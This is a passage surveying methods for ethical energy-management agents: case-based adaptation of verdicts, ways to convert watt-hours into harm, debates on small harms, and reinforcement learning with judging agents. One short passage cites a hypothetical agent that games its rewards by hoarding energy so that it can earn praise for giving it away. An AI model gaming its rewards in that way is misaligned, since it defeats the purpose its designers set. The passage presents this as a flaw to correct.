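A rule may also hold only in some contexts. Badra and colleagues give the example of replacing an egg with 100 grams of tofu, which works in a cake or mayonnaise but not in an omelette. Someone who writes a rule about the next 100 Wh likewise has to say which evenings it covers.

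Another approach is to store how the system reached the old solution and repeat those steps for the new problem. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues call this generative adaptation. For example, an agent that checks a recorded solar surplus against 600 Wh instead of 500 Wh repeats the old derivation, so it needs no rule about the extra 100 Wh. This doesn't work if the case contains only a score or a survey percentage, because there is no derivation to repeat.

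### Learning rules from pairs of cases

Kathleen Hanney and Mark Keane proposed in 1996 that a system could learn its adaptation rules from the case base. Their method, the case difference heuristic, compares two stored cases and attributes the difference between their solutions to the differences between their problems. Jalali and Leake (2014), in *An Ensemble Approach to Adaptation-Guided Retrieval*, illustrate it with two apartments that differ only in size. One is 100 square feet larger and costs $20 more a month, which suggests the rule that 100 extra square feet add $20 to the rent.

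The energy agent could treat scores in the same way. Suppose that in one situation 300 Wh scored 0.9 and 400 Wh scored 0.8, so 100 Wh more cost 0.1. The agent has also stored 500 Wh with a score of 0.7. It applies the difference to that case and gives 600 Wh a score of

0.7 + (0.8 − 0.9) = 0.6.

The agent can now score 600 Wh without anyone having written a theory of fair energy use, but the same pair of cases supports other rules. If 100 Wh more reduces the score by a ninth, instead of by a fixed 0.1, then 600 Wh scores 0.62. If the reduction depends on the percentage increase in consumption, the drop of 0.1 corresponds to an increase of a third. Going from 500 to 600 Wh is an increase of only a fifth, so 600 Wh scores 0.64. Jalali and Leake acknowledge that one difference can suggest several rules, but they set aside how to find the right one. According to Leake and colleagues, a person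 normally decides whether an adjustment should be a fixed amount or a percentage.

Hanney and Keane tested their method on the prices of flats and houses and on the response time of a servo mechanism. D'Aquin and colleagues report that the system did better with the learned rules than without adaptation.

The method fails if there is a limit at 550 Wh. For example, if consumption above the limit leaves a neighbour without heating, an informed judge might give 600 Wh a score of 0.2, but the agent would still give it 0.6. The agent's three cases are all below the limit, and every pair of them supports a drop of 0.1 per 100 Wh. The rule therefore looks reliable, and more verdicts below 550 Wh would strengthen that impression.

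A verdict from above the limit would show that something was wrong, but not where. If 700 Wh scored 0.1, the agent would infer a drop of 0.3 per 100 Wh from the 500 and 700 Wh cases. It would then score 600 Wh at 0.4, which is still too high, and 540 Wh at 0.58, which is too low if the original rule was correct below the limit.

An agent can also miss the limit when it compares labels. If 300, 400 and 500 Wh were ethical on an earlier evening, while 600 and 700 Wh were unethical, then three of the four pairs that are 100 Wh apart show no change of label. An agent that followed the majority would conclude that 100 Wh more makes no difference, and it would call 600 Wh ethical tonight. Only the pair that crosses the limit shows the correct change, but the agent can't identify it by the size of the difference, which is the same for all four pairs.

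### Mining differences and asking an expert

A rule can handle a jump if it refers to the limit. d'Aquin and colleagues found such a rule with CABAMAKA, a program they built for a system that supports decisions about breast cancer treatment. Each case in the system comes from statistical studies and describes a class of patients, not an individual. The program breaks each case into yes-or-no properties, such as "under 70" or "tumour of 4 cm or more". For every ordered pair of cases, it records which properties of the patients and the treatment stay the same, disappear or appear. It then searches for combinations of changes that occur in at least 10% of the pairs.

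The 647 cases gave 647 × 646 = 417,962 ordered pairs. The program found 2,344 combinations in about two minutes, and 208 of them included a change in both the patients and the treatment. An expert then had to interpret these, correct any resulting rules and attach an explanation to each. In one combination, both classes of patients were under 70, the tumour size went from under 4 cm to 4 cm or more, and a partial mastectomy became a radical one. The expert read this as a rule for making the same change to other treatment plans.

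The energy agent could use a rule that changes "ethical" to "unethical" when consumption goes from below 550 Wh to above it. However, CABAMAKA built its yes-or-no properties from thresholds that already appeared in its cases and medical knowledge, such as 4 cm, and then found how treatment changed across them. The program can't propose a rule about 550 Wh unless someone has already recorded it as a threshold.

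The 10% requirement also removes rare differences. If the program includes every pair of cases, a property that the new case has and the old one lacks must occur in at least 73 of the 647 cases to meet the requirement. Households with a seriously ill member may be rarer than that, though illness could matter more than anything else in the record. The builder could lower the requirement, but the expert would then have more combinations to read.

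The overall quality of the rules is hard to judge. d'Aquin and colleagues chose the mastectomy rule as an example because it was simple, and they say an effective evaluation would need more substantial experiments.

Experts also have to judge CABAMAKA's candidates without a particular problem in mind. Some systems instead request help when a particular problem requires it. DIAL, which plans responses to disasters, first looks for a stored adaptation that fits, then tries a general rule. If neither works, a person adapts the plan, and DIAL stores the steps for reuse if the person succeeds. An energy agent could save a resident's correction in the same way, together with the difference that prompted it.

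Badra and colleagues combined the two ideas in Taaable, a cooking program with 862 recipes. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese soup with leeks and no peanut oil. The program retrieves a wonton soup recipe and removes the peanut oil. The user objects that the recipe needs oil to sauté the bok choy. The program then compares recipes that use peanut oil with recipes that use other oils and suggests olive oil. The user accepts, and the program stores the substitution for later use.

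Earlier in the paper, Badra and colleagues say that the right substitute in this soup is sesame oil, not olive oil. So their example ends with the program learning a rule they consider wrong, because one user was happy with it. They ask how anyone can be sure that a particular user's knowledge is valuable, and suggest letting users revise each other's contributions. An energy agent would need such revision even more, since the resident who approves a rule about fair shares may also benefit from it.

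### Neural networks trained on differences

An extra 100 Wh can matter in the evening but not at noon, so the difference in solutions between one pair of cases may not apply to another pair. Leake and colleagues trained a neural network to take this into account. It takes the difference between two problems, with a description of the retrieved case for context, and predicts the difference between their solutions, which the system then adds to the retrieved solution.

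They tested it on noise from aircraft wing sections (1,503 cases) and on car prices (6,629 cases). Before training, they removed the cases most similar to each test problem so that the test problems would be unfamiliar. The table gives the average squared errors, where lower is better.

| Method | Wing noise, 100 cases removed | Wing noise, 500 removed | Car prices, none removed | Car prices, 100 removed |
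|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest case | 1.374 | 2.403 | 0.065 | 2.039 |
| Adapt it using the best-matching pair of cases | 1.175 | 2.593 | 0.076 | 1.973 |
| Adapt it using the network | 0.484 | 1.168 | 0.029 | 0.256 |
| Predict the answer directly with a network | 0.409 | 1.267 | 0.035 | 0.560 |

Adapting with a single pair was only slightly better than copying in two of these tests and worse in the other two. Leake and colleagues suspect that the system couldn't reliably choose the right pair. The network's error was less than half that of copying in all four tests. On unfamiliar cars, it was also less than half that of a network that predicted prices directly, although that result comes from only 50 test problems.

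This is encouraging for an ethical reasoner, which will often meet unfamiliar problems because it has few cases. But the networks had thousands of training pairs, built from hundreds or thousands of measured answers. A builder with 100 verdicts can form 9,900 ordered pairs, but these contain only 100 judgments, and each mistaken one affects 198 pairs. Residents would also find the result harder to challenge, because they could inspect the 500 Wh case that the agent retrieved but not why the network took 0.1 off its score.

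Adaptation can also make the answer from a well-matched case less accurate. *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that estimates a person's age from a photograph by retrieving a similar face and adjusting that face's age. With a simple distance function, the adjustment cut the average error from 9.6 to 8.1 years, but with one trained to find faces of the same age, it raised the error from 7.5 to 7.9 years. The adaptation network had learned from random pairs of faces, which did not prepare it for the small differences between a face and its closest match.

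The adjustment did help with unfamiliar faces, reducing the trained distance's error from 14.8 to 12.0 years when the system had only faces of people aged 20 to 50 and was estimating the ages of people aged 50 to 70. A builder who trains an energy agent's distance and adaptation separately should therefore check whether adaptation improves the verdicts on familiar evenings as well as unusual ones.

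Some researchers now want agents based on language models to learn general lessons from cases too. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), most existing work still shows the model past cases as examples. The paper proposes extracting reusable professional knowledge from those cases instead.

### Adapting numbers by rates of change

When verdicts are scores and features are numbers, a builder can use rates of change, which are easier to inspect than a network. The basic formula is

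new score ≈ old score + Σ (rate of change for feature i × difference in feature i).

In the running example, the rate for consumption is −0.001 per watt-hour, so consuming 100 Wh more lowers the verdict by 0.1. The system estimates the rates around a case by fitting a straight line to the nearby cases, or a flat surface if there are several features, and giving the closest cases the most weight.

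McDonnell uses these rates to choose which pairs of cases to learn from. Earlier researchers worried that a difference between cases far from the new problem might not apply to it, so some preferred nearby pairs. That preference excludes many useful pairs. An extra bedroom, for instance, may add as much to the price of a house with five bedrooms as to one with a single bedroom. McDonnell's system accepts a distant pair if the rates of change there resemble those around the new problem. An energy agent could then learn about tonight from a cold evening last winter and ignore yesterday's sunny noon, when the rate was close to zero.

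Each prediction of this kind depends on three stored scores, one from the retrieved case and two from the pair. McDonnell points out that this triples the variance of the error compared with a single case. If judges' scores typically vary by 0.05, an adapted score will typically vary by about 0.09, almost as much as the 0.1 that the agent is trying to subtract. McDonnell's system averages several predictions to reduce this error. It performed well against standard prediction methods on a range of datasets.

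Rates of change don't help predict the drop in score at the 550 Wh limit, because cases below it give a steady rate of −0.001. *An Algorithm for Adaptation in Case-based Reasoning* offers a more cautious method, which calculates an interval of admissible values for each number in the new solution. If the builder thinks that 100 Wh more could lower the score by anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the agent gives 600 Wh a range from 0.2 to 0.65. The agent could refer the decision to a person when the range is this wide. But a builder who doesn't suspect a limit has no reason to allow for a drop of 0.5.

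### The easiest case to adapt

These methods usually start from the most similar case. Smyth and Keane used 45 problems for Déjà Vu to test whether this case is also the easiest to adapt. A standard similarity measure picked the most adaptable case 70% of the time when the case base held 45 cases from one mill layout, but only 12% of the time when it held 120 cases from eight layouts. The measure ranked cases from the same layout as the problem higher because their vehicles and locations matched exactly, although cases from other layouts often needed less adaptation.

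Smyth and Keane's alternative, adaptation-guided retrieval, uses the adaptation rules during the search. It rejects a case if no rule can deal with one of the relevant differences, and ranks the remaining cases by how much the system would have to change them. It found the most adaptable case every time in both trials, but the method selects for estimated adaptability, so the time it saves is better evidence in its favor. In another experiment, the system solved 45 problems in about 120 seconds, compared with 280 when it used ordinary similarity.

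Suppose a household wants 600 Wh for heating tonight. In one stored case, the same household used 580 Wh to warm its swimming pool on an equally cold evening, which scored 0.1. In another, a different household used 400 Wh for heating, which scored 0.8. A distance function that gives a lot of weight to the household and the amount would select the pool case. But the agent has no rule for adapting a verdict on pool warming to heating, only one for adjusting a verdict when the amount changes. It should therefore start from the 400 Wh case and subtract 0.2 for the extra 200 Wh, which gives 0.6 if there is no limit between the two amounts.

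If the builder tunes only the distance, the agent may learn to prefer the heating case, but it will still copy the 0.8. Smyth and Keane add that a similarity measure tuned to find adaptable cases implicitly contains the knowledge their method states explicitly. The builder has to find the weights by trial and error, and may have to start again whenever the rules change. Residents would also find it easier to discuss a rule that 100 Wh lowers the verdict by 0.1 than a weight that mixes the relevance of a case with the effect of a difference on its verdict.

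Adaptation-guided retrieval depends on good rules, and those for ethics will probably have gaps. Jalali and Leake tested it on predicting fuel economy, car prices, house prices and computer hardware performance, with rules generated automatically from pairs of cases. When the system adapted five cases with one rule each, its errors were larger in all four domains than if it had averaged the nearest cases. When it chose cases that had several suitable rules and combined the adjustments, its errors were 6% to 24% smaller than with simple averaging. Combining rules evens out their random errors, but it would not help an agent whose cases all lie below 550 Wh, because all of its rules would be wrong in the same way.

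### Why verdicts are harder to adapt than prices

Most of these tests used prices or physical measurements, where a small error does little harm. An estimated rent of $1,010 is close enough if the true rent is $1,000. But if the limit is 550 Wh, labelling 551 Wh "ethical" is wrong. Scores don't entirely avoid this problem, since the agent must still either take the energy or leave it. If it acts on any score above 0.5, its adapted score of 0.6 permits an action that the informed judge would have scored at 0.2. Medical treatments and doses can also have thresholds, as the mastectomy rule shows, but doctors can use patients' outcomes to help set them.

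People also disagree about the right verdict, and this can distort the differences that the agent learns from. Suppose a lenient resident scored 300 Wh at 0.9 and a strict one scored 400 Wh at 0.6. From this pair, the agent would infer that an extra 100 Wh lowers the score by 0.3, although each resident might have deducted only 0.1. The other 0.2 would come from the residents' difference in strictness. The builder could compare only verdicts by the same person, but that would leave far fewer pairs.

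Finally, the agent may never find out that an adapted verdict was wrong. Taaable's user could tell at once that the soup needed oil. But if an energy agent gives 600 Wh of consumption too low a score, it won't consume that much, so it won't discover that nobody would have minded. If the score is too high, the heating may fail for a neighbour who doesn't know why.

Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that most case-based systems store only the problem and the final solution, assuming that the solution worked. An energy agent built this way would store its own 0.6 as the verdict on 600 Wh. When it next compared pairs, it would find that the verdicts on 500 and 600 Wh differed by 0.1 and count this as evidence that its rule holds beyond the limit. If the agent marks such verdicts as unevaluated, as Aamodt and Plaza recommend for cases whose results are not yet known, it can leave them out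 when it learns rules.

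## Converting energy use into ethical impact

The rule that an extra 100 Wh lowers the score by 0.1 converts watt-hours directly into a change of verdict, without accounting for what the energy does. A builder could instead try to work out the number from the energy's effects. An extra 100 Wh runs a one-kilowatt heater for six minutes. This has physical effects, such as a warmer room and more carbon dioxide (CO2) from a power station, which do some good or harm to people and the environment. An engineer can calculate how much CO2 the heater causes, and economists and doctors can estimate the harm it does, but deciding whether that harm makes the action unethical is a moral judgment.

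### Four routes for the same 100 Wh

Emissions are the impact most nearly proportional to energy use. American power stations emitted an average of 373 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2022 (823 pounds per megawatt-hour), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so an extra 100 Wh adds about 37 g. In France, where most electricity is nuclear, the grid operator RTE reported a little over 20 g per kWh for 2024, so the same 100 Wh adds about 2 g.

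These averages can mislead, because the emissions depend on which power station increases its output when the household turns up its heater. On a winter evening in France, that could be a gas-fired station, which emits around 400 g per kWh. During a solar surplus, the extra 100 Wh may add no emissions.

The builder needs an estimate of the damage per tonne to convert grams of CO2 into harm. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) estimates $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, so 37 g does about 0.7 cents of damage. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates more than $1,000 a tonne, or about 4 cents for 37 g. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates one death for every 4,434 tonnes. If each death means 40 lost years of life, 37 g of CO2 corresponds to about 11 lost seconds.

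Dollar estimates already include a moral choice about how much less a harm counts because it happens later. The EPA's figure falls to $120 if future harms lose 2.5% of their weight each year and rises to $340 if they lose 1.5%.

Accounting for the grid's capacity gives a very different result. Suppose 20 homes share a supply of 10.5 kWh in a given hour and each uses 500 Wh, for a total of 10 kWh. Five homes can increase their use to 600 Wh each without affecting anyone, but a sixth brings the total to 10.6 kWh, which exceeds the supply. If all 20 homes use 600 Wh, they need 12 kWh and are 1.5 kWh short.

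The harm from exceeding the limit depends on the equipment. If the neighbourhood buys the missing energy elsewhere, the harm grows with each watt-hour above the limit. If a fuse blows instead, all 20 homes lose power at once, and one home's extra 100 Wh makes a difference only if exactly five other homes are also using 600 Wh. The fuse holds if fewer are, and blows anyway if more are. If each of the other 19 homes independently has a 20% chance of using 600 Wh, the chance of exactly five is about 16%. The agent needs a forecast like this to judge its action, and the 500 Wh case doesn't contain one.

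To judge fair shares, the agent could use the Gini index, which Chaput and colleagues mention as a way to measure how fair a situation is. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. For n homes with an average consumption of μ, it is

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × μ),

where the sum includes every pair of homes twice, once in each order. If all 20 homes use 500 Wh, G is 0. If one of them goes up to 600 Wh, it differs by 100 Wh from each of the other 19, so the sum is 3,800. The average is now 505 Wh, and G is 3,800 / (2 × 400 × 505) = 0.0094. But if that home had been using only 400 Wh, another 100 Wh would bring it level with the others and reduce G from 0.0096 to 0.

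The index does not depend on total energy use, so it is also 0 when all 20 homes use 600 Wh and the supply runs out. It does not measure need either. The World Health Organization's housing guidelines (2018) recommend keeping homes at 18 °C or above in cold weather, and warmer if necessary for vulnerable people. An extra 100 Wh of heating might help prevent an illness in a frail person's cold home, but it does no good in an empty room unless it stops the pipes from freezing. Once a home is comfortable, more heat adds little benefit, and in a heatwave it is dangerous.

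| Route | Effect of an extra 100 Wh | How the effect changes |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | About 37 g of CO2 in the US, 2 g in France | Roughly proportional to the energy used |
| Capacity | None for the first five homes, a shortage from the sixth | Has a threshold |
| Fair shares | Gini index rises from 0 to 0.0094, or falls from 0.0096 to 0 | Reverses at the equal share |
| Need | Large in a frail person's cold home, close to none in an empty room | Levels off, and reverses in a heatwave |

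A fixed deduction per watt-hour works only for emissions, and only while the same kind of power station meets the extra demand. A builder who models all four routes still has to combine them, and no physical fact determines how many grams of CO2 are as bad as a given rise in the Gini index. Money would provide a common unit, but the amount people will pay for warmth depends on how much they have, so heating a rich household's swimming pool could count for more than heating a poor household's home.

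### Whether such small effects count

Some philosophers would deny that 37 g of CO2 does any harm. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers driving a car that burns a lot of fuel, just for fun. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, and Sinnott-Armstrong argues that it makes no difference to anyone's welfare, much as adding a quart of water makes no difference to a river that is about to flood. Sinnott-Armstrong examines many moral principles and finds none that shows the drive is wrong, though people may still have a duty to press governments to act. If this is right, the builder should leave emissions out of the verdict on using 600 Wh.

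One reply is to divide the total harm among emitters. Nolt (2011) calculated in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* that the average American is responsible for about one part in two billion of current and near-future emissions over a lifetime. If those emissions seriously harm or kill four billion people over the next thousand years, the average American's share is two people. Hiller (2011) scaled this down to a single Sunday drive in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* and concluded that the drive's expected harm is about as bad as ruining someone's afternoon.

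However, a share of the total is only an average and does not show that any particular contribution does harm. If six of the 20 homes each use an extra 100 Wh and cause a shortage, this method assigns each of them a sixth of the responsibility. But if only five use the extra energy, there is no shortage and none of them has harmed anyone.

Broome (2019) argues in *Against Denialism* that individual contributions to climate change matter. The atmosphere is so unstable that even one person's emissions will eventually change which storms occur and where, so some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and others will be saved. Nobody can predict who they will be, but since more CO2 makes the climate worse overall, the expected harm (the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability) is greater than zero.

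Kagan (2011) makes a similar argument about thresholds in *Do I Make a Difference?*. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the orders, but 1 in 25 triggers an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase adds one. Similarly, if a power company runs another generator for every 10 kWh of demand, an extra 100 Wh of demand has a 1% chance of causing it to generate another 10 kWh, so on average it adds 100 Wh of generation.

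This works if the customer has no idea how close the butcher is to the next order. Nefsky (2011), in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that Kagan has not shown that the expected harm outweighs the benefit in every threshold case, because the expected harm depends on how likely the act is to trigger the harm. If an agent in one of the 20 homes knows that the other 19 are each using 500 Wh, it can be certain that using 600 Wh will not exhaust the supply. If it knows that they are each using 600 Wh and that the fuse will blow, it can be certain that using 500 Wh will not prevent the blackout. The expected harm of its extra 100 Wh is zero in both cases, even though in the second the 20 homes together cause a blackout.

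Kagan also argued that every collective harm of this kind must have a threshold, because a series of steps that each make no difference to how someone feels could not add up to a large difference. Nefsky compares this reasoning to the paradox of the heap. A neighbour's flat might cool so gradually, one watt-hour at a time, that the neighbour doesn't start to feel worse at any particular watt-hour. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests that people can help to prevent a harm even if their own act does not affect whether it happens, as long as the harm could still come about partly because too few people act that way.

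Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is much weaker for the designer of an energy agent than for someone taking a Sunday drive. If a company installs the same agent in a million American homes and each one uses an extra 100 Wh every evening, together they add about 37 tonnes of CO2 each evening and 13,600 tonnes a year. By Bressler's estimate, a year of these emissions would kill about three people. The designer is choosing for all million homes, and so has good reason to include emissions in the calculation whether or not one household's 37 g matters morally.

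### Rewards in place of stored verdicts

Chaput and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of stored verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. The designer writes the reward function that produces these numbers, and so has to specify how energy use converts into ethical impact.

The agents manage buildings in a simulated neighbourhood that has its own hydroelectric plant. Each building also has solar panels and a battery. The simulator's documentation, *The SmartGrid use-case*, explains that the neighbourhood can also draw unlimited energy from the national grid, whose sources pollute more. Exceeding the local supply therefore causes pollution but never a power cut. Every hour, each agent receives 11 observations, such as the time and the energy available. It then chooses six amounts, including how much energy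 to consume, store, give away and buy. A household can choose anything from 0 to 2,500 Wh for each.

The simulator converts consumption into "comfort", a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much of its energy need a building has met. The released code, *Source code for smartgrid.agents.profile.comfort*, offers three curves. If a household needs 1,000 Wh, going from 500 to 600 Wh raises its comfort from 0.50 to 0.73 on the "neutral" curve, from 0.95 to 0.99 on the "flexible" curve and from 0.03 to 0.21 on the "strict" curve. If it needs only 500 Wh, the same increase raises its comfort on the neutral curve from 0.993 to 0.999. The code's comments suggest strict curves for important buildings such as hospitals. When agents try to make everyone equally comfortable, a building with a strict curve gets more energy, so the designer sets priorities by choosing the curves.

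The figures for need are cruder. Chapter 3 of Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, explains that they come from data on the energy consumption of typical buildings in Anchorage, Alaska, on the assumption that people needed whatever such buildings used. The simulator therefore gives every household the same need at a given hour, whether the home is empty or occupied by a frail person.

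Most of the reward functions compare the neighbourhood as it is with the neighbourhood as it would be if the agent had not acted:

reward for agent i = G(all actions) − G(all actions except i's),

where G now stands for a score for the whole neighbourhood. The simplest alternatives create bad incentives. If every agent receives the score of the whole group, a greedy agent benefits from the restraint of the others. If each agent's reward depends only on its own results, it has no reason to leave anything for its neighbours.

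The equity reward uses the Hoover index, the fraction of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. For one home at 600 Wh and 19 at 500 Wh, the index is 0.0094, the same as the Gini index. But the simulator applies the Hoover index to comfort instead of watt-hours, so a building that needs more energy can use more without making the neighbourhood less equal.

Another reward penalises over-consumption, the share of the energy used that exceeds the local supply. (The printed formula subtracts two shares from 1 instead of comparing them, but the description makes the intention clear.) In the example with 20 homes, a single home using 600 Wh causes no over-consumption and receives no penalty. If the other 19 homes also use 600 Wh, using 600 Wh instead of 500 Wh raises the neighbourhood's over-consumption from 1.4 of 11.9 kWh (11.8%) to 1.5 of 12 kWh (12.5%), which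 lowers the home's reward by about 0.7 percentage points.

An agent could avoid over-consumption by using no energy at all, or maximise its comfort by using as much as possible. Chaput and colleagues therefore combine the two, in one version as a weighted sum:

reward = 0.8 × over-consumption reward + 0.2 × comfort.

With this formula, the designer has made the answer to the question about 600 Wh depend on the household's need. When the other homes all use 600 Wh, using 600 Wh instead of 500 Wh lowers the over-consumption part by 0.8 × 0.0074, or about 0.006. On the neutral curve, it raises the comfort part by 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046 if the household needs 1,000 Wh, but by only 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.001 if it needs 500 Wh. So 600 Wh is better for the household that needs 1,000 Wh and worse for the one that is already comfortable at 500 Wh.

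This is a sensible answer that no longer requires finding a similar past case, but it depends on the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for which Chaput and colleagues give no moral argument. They call this weighted sum of rewards rather naive. They also tried multiplying the two parts, which makes it harder for one to compensate for the other. An agent that scores 0.1 for over-consumption and 0.9 for comfort gets 0.26 from the weighted sum but only 0.09 from the product.

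Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes has the same weakness as judging acts by their expected harm. Suppose G measured only whether the lights stayed on, and all 20 homes used 600 Wh. If any one home were removed, the other 19 would still need 11.4 kWh from a supply of 10.5 kWh, so no single agent would make a difference. Each would receive a reward of zero, and none would learn to use less. The over-consumption reward avoids this because it measures how far the neighbourhood exceeds the limit.

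### How the agents learn

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell contains an "interest", an estimate of the reward the agent can expect from taking that action in that state, including future rewards, with more distant ones counting for less. Continuous quantities such as watt-hours would require an infinite table. Chaput and colleagues solve this with self-organizing maps, building on earlier work by Andrew Smith. A self-organizing map is a grid of units, each with a list of numbers called a prototype, and the program gradually moves the prototypes towards the data it receives.

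Their algorithm, QSOM, uses one map for states and another for actions. The best settings they found have 144 state prototypes and 9 action prototypes, so the table has 1,296 cells. Each hour, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It finds the state prototype closest to its 11 observations.
2. It looks up the nine interests in that row and picks an action at random, with a higher probability for actions of higher interest.
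3. It adds random noise to the amounts in the action's prototype and carries out the result. If the prototype's consumption is 500 Wh, the noise might turn it into 600 Wh.
4. It receives a reward and observes the new state. It then adds the reward to 0.9 times the highest interest available in the new state. If the total is higher than the old interest, it treats 600 Wh as an improvement and moves the prototype a fifth of the way towards it, to 520 Wh.
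5. It moves the old interest towards the same total.
6. It moves the state prototypes towards the observations.

Suppose the old interest was 6, the reward for 600 Wh is 0.8 and the highest interest in the new state is 6.2. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.38. This is higher than 6, so the agent shifts towards 600 Wh. With a learning rate of 0.6, the interest rises to 6 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 6.23.

The second algorithm, QDSOM, uses dynamic self-organizing maps. If one prototype is already close to a new observation, the map barely changes the others, so the prototypes spread over the whole range of situations instead of crowding around the common ones. Both algorithms keep their learning rates constant because the agents have to keep adapting in case the reward function changes. Programs of this kind usually lower the rates over time so that the agent settles on one behaviour.

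The agents still depend on a distance function, because the state map groups observations by straight-line distance. Each observation runs from 0 to 1, and all have equal weight. The simulator records the hour as a fraction of the day, so 11 p.m. (0.96) and midnight (0) are almost as far apart as possible on that feature, despite being consecutive hours. States that share a prototype also share their nine interests. If the map groups an evening with ample supply and one with a slight shortage under the same prototype, the agent has a single estimate for 500 Wh on both.

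Chaput and colleagues compared their algorithms with DDPG and MADDPG, two established methods that use neural networks. They ran each algorithm ten times per setting, in neighbourhoods of 26 and about 100 buildings. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for the smaller neighbourhood with needs that vary over the year. In the last row, the reward covers only over-consumption at first, then adds equity after 2,000 steps and comfort after 6,000.

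| Reward function | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Over-consumption | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Weighted sum | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Changes twice | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Across all settings, QSOM was significantly better than DDPG in 20 of 24 comparisons and better than MADDPG in all 24. The team tested the algorithms only on this simulator, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

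The scores measure how well the agents earned their rewards, not how ethically they behaved. For example, a neighbourhood in which every home was equally cold would score 1.00 for equity. Chapter 4 of the thesis, *Learning behaviours*, acknowledges that the equity reward also reflects only the present hour, although a household that went short earlier might be entitled to more than the average now.

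### Judges with rules and arguments

Residents and regulators may struggle to see what behavior a mathematical reward function encourages. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior (2021)* proposed replacing it with judging agents, programs that evaluate the learning agents' actions using explicit moral rules. Chapter 5 of the thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, describes two versions, both with four judges, one each for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

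In the version called LAJIMA, the judges use logical rules to label each of the six amounts in an action "moral", "immoral" or "neutral". Under one rule, buying up to 100 units of energy from the national grid is moral, and buying more is immoral. Each judge's score is the number of "moral" labels divided by the total number of "moral" and "immoral" labels, or 0.5 if every label is "neutral". The reward is the average of the judges' scores. If one judge gives a single "moral" label and another gives one "moral" and two "immoral", their scores are 1 and 1/3, and the reward is 2/3.

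In the other version, AJAR, each judge has a graph of arguments that can attack one another. For example, "the agent consumed more than the average" attacks "the agent did not consume too much" and is attacked by "the agent had been short of energy for several hours". The judge removes the arguments that are false in the current situation, then any that other arguments defeat. It calculates a score from the remaining arguments for and against the action.

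Suppose a judge has three arguments against an action, which apply if the agent consumed at least 10%, 20% or 30% more than the average. A home that uses 600 Wh while 19 others use 500 Wh is 19% above the average of 505 Wh, so only the 10% argument applies. With no arguments in favour, one of the thesis's scoring formulas gives 0.5 − 0.5/3 = 0.33, compared with 0.5 if the home had used 500 Wh. If the home had been short of energy for several hours, an argument citing the shortage could defeat the 10% argument and restore the score to 0.5, which compensates the home in a way the equity formula could not.

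Arguments also make it easier to correct an agent that exploits its rewards. A hypothetical example in the thesis is an agent that hoards energy in one hour to earn praise for giving it away in the next. The designer can add an argument about the hoarding that attacks the argument for praise.

Rules with thresholds are hard for agents to learn from. If a judge approves of consumption only up to 10% above the average, an agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets no more reward than before, and it may abandon an approach that was working. A reward that falls smoothly with each watt-hour consumed is easier to learn from, so a designer may be tempted to smooth out a limit that matters morally, such as the point at which a neighbour has too little energy.

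With AJAR, the learning agents scored above 0.9 in every scenario. With LAJIMA, they scored nearly 1 when judged only on affordability or only on security of supply, but about 0.5 when judged only on inclusiveness. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) also report that agents still comply when the judges' rules change. But the designers wrote all the rules themselves. Chapter 7 of the thesis, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, describes the work as a proof of concept and recommends that users, philosophers and others affected take part in such choices.

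### What an average hides

The four judges produce four scores, but the learning algorithm accepts only one number. Chapter 6 of the thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, shows that averaging the scores hides trade-offs between values. Suppose an agent must choose among three actions based on two values. One action has an interest of 0.5 for both values, another has 1 and 0, and the third has 0 and 1. All three actions average 0.5, so the agent might as well choose at random. A person would see a choice between partly satisfying both values and fully satisfying one while neglecting the other.

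In the energy case, the two values could be the household's comfort and equity among neighbours. If an agent stores only a single score of 0.5 for using 600 Wh, that score could mean that the action was middling on both values or that it kept one family warm at the expense of another. A case base that records a verdict as one number has the same ambiguity.

Using the lowest score instead of the average would expose a neglected value, but it ignores the other scores, so 0.2 and 0.2 give the same result as 0.2 and 0.8. If a badly designed judge never gives more than 0.2, the agent gets no credit for improving in any other respect. The thesis therefore also tests picking one judge's score at random, with low scores more likely to be picked. With scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the agent would receive the 0.1 three times in four.

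A further extension of the algorithms keeps a separate interest for each value. The user sets a threshold for each one, such as 80% of the highest attainable interest for comfort and 75% for equity. The agent discards any action that another action matches or beats on every value. If none of the remaining actions meets all the thresholds, the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and asks the user to choose. This avoids weights such as 0.8 and 0.2, which imply that a gain in one value can always offset a loss in another. Chaput (2025) still argues for involving people this way, because they rank values differently in different contexts.

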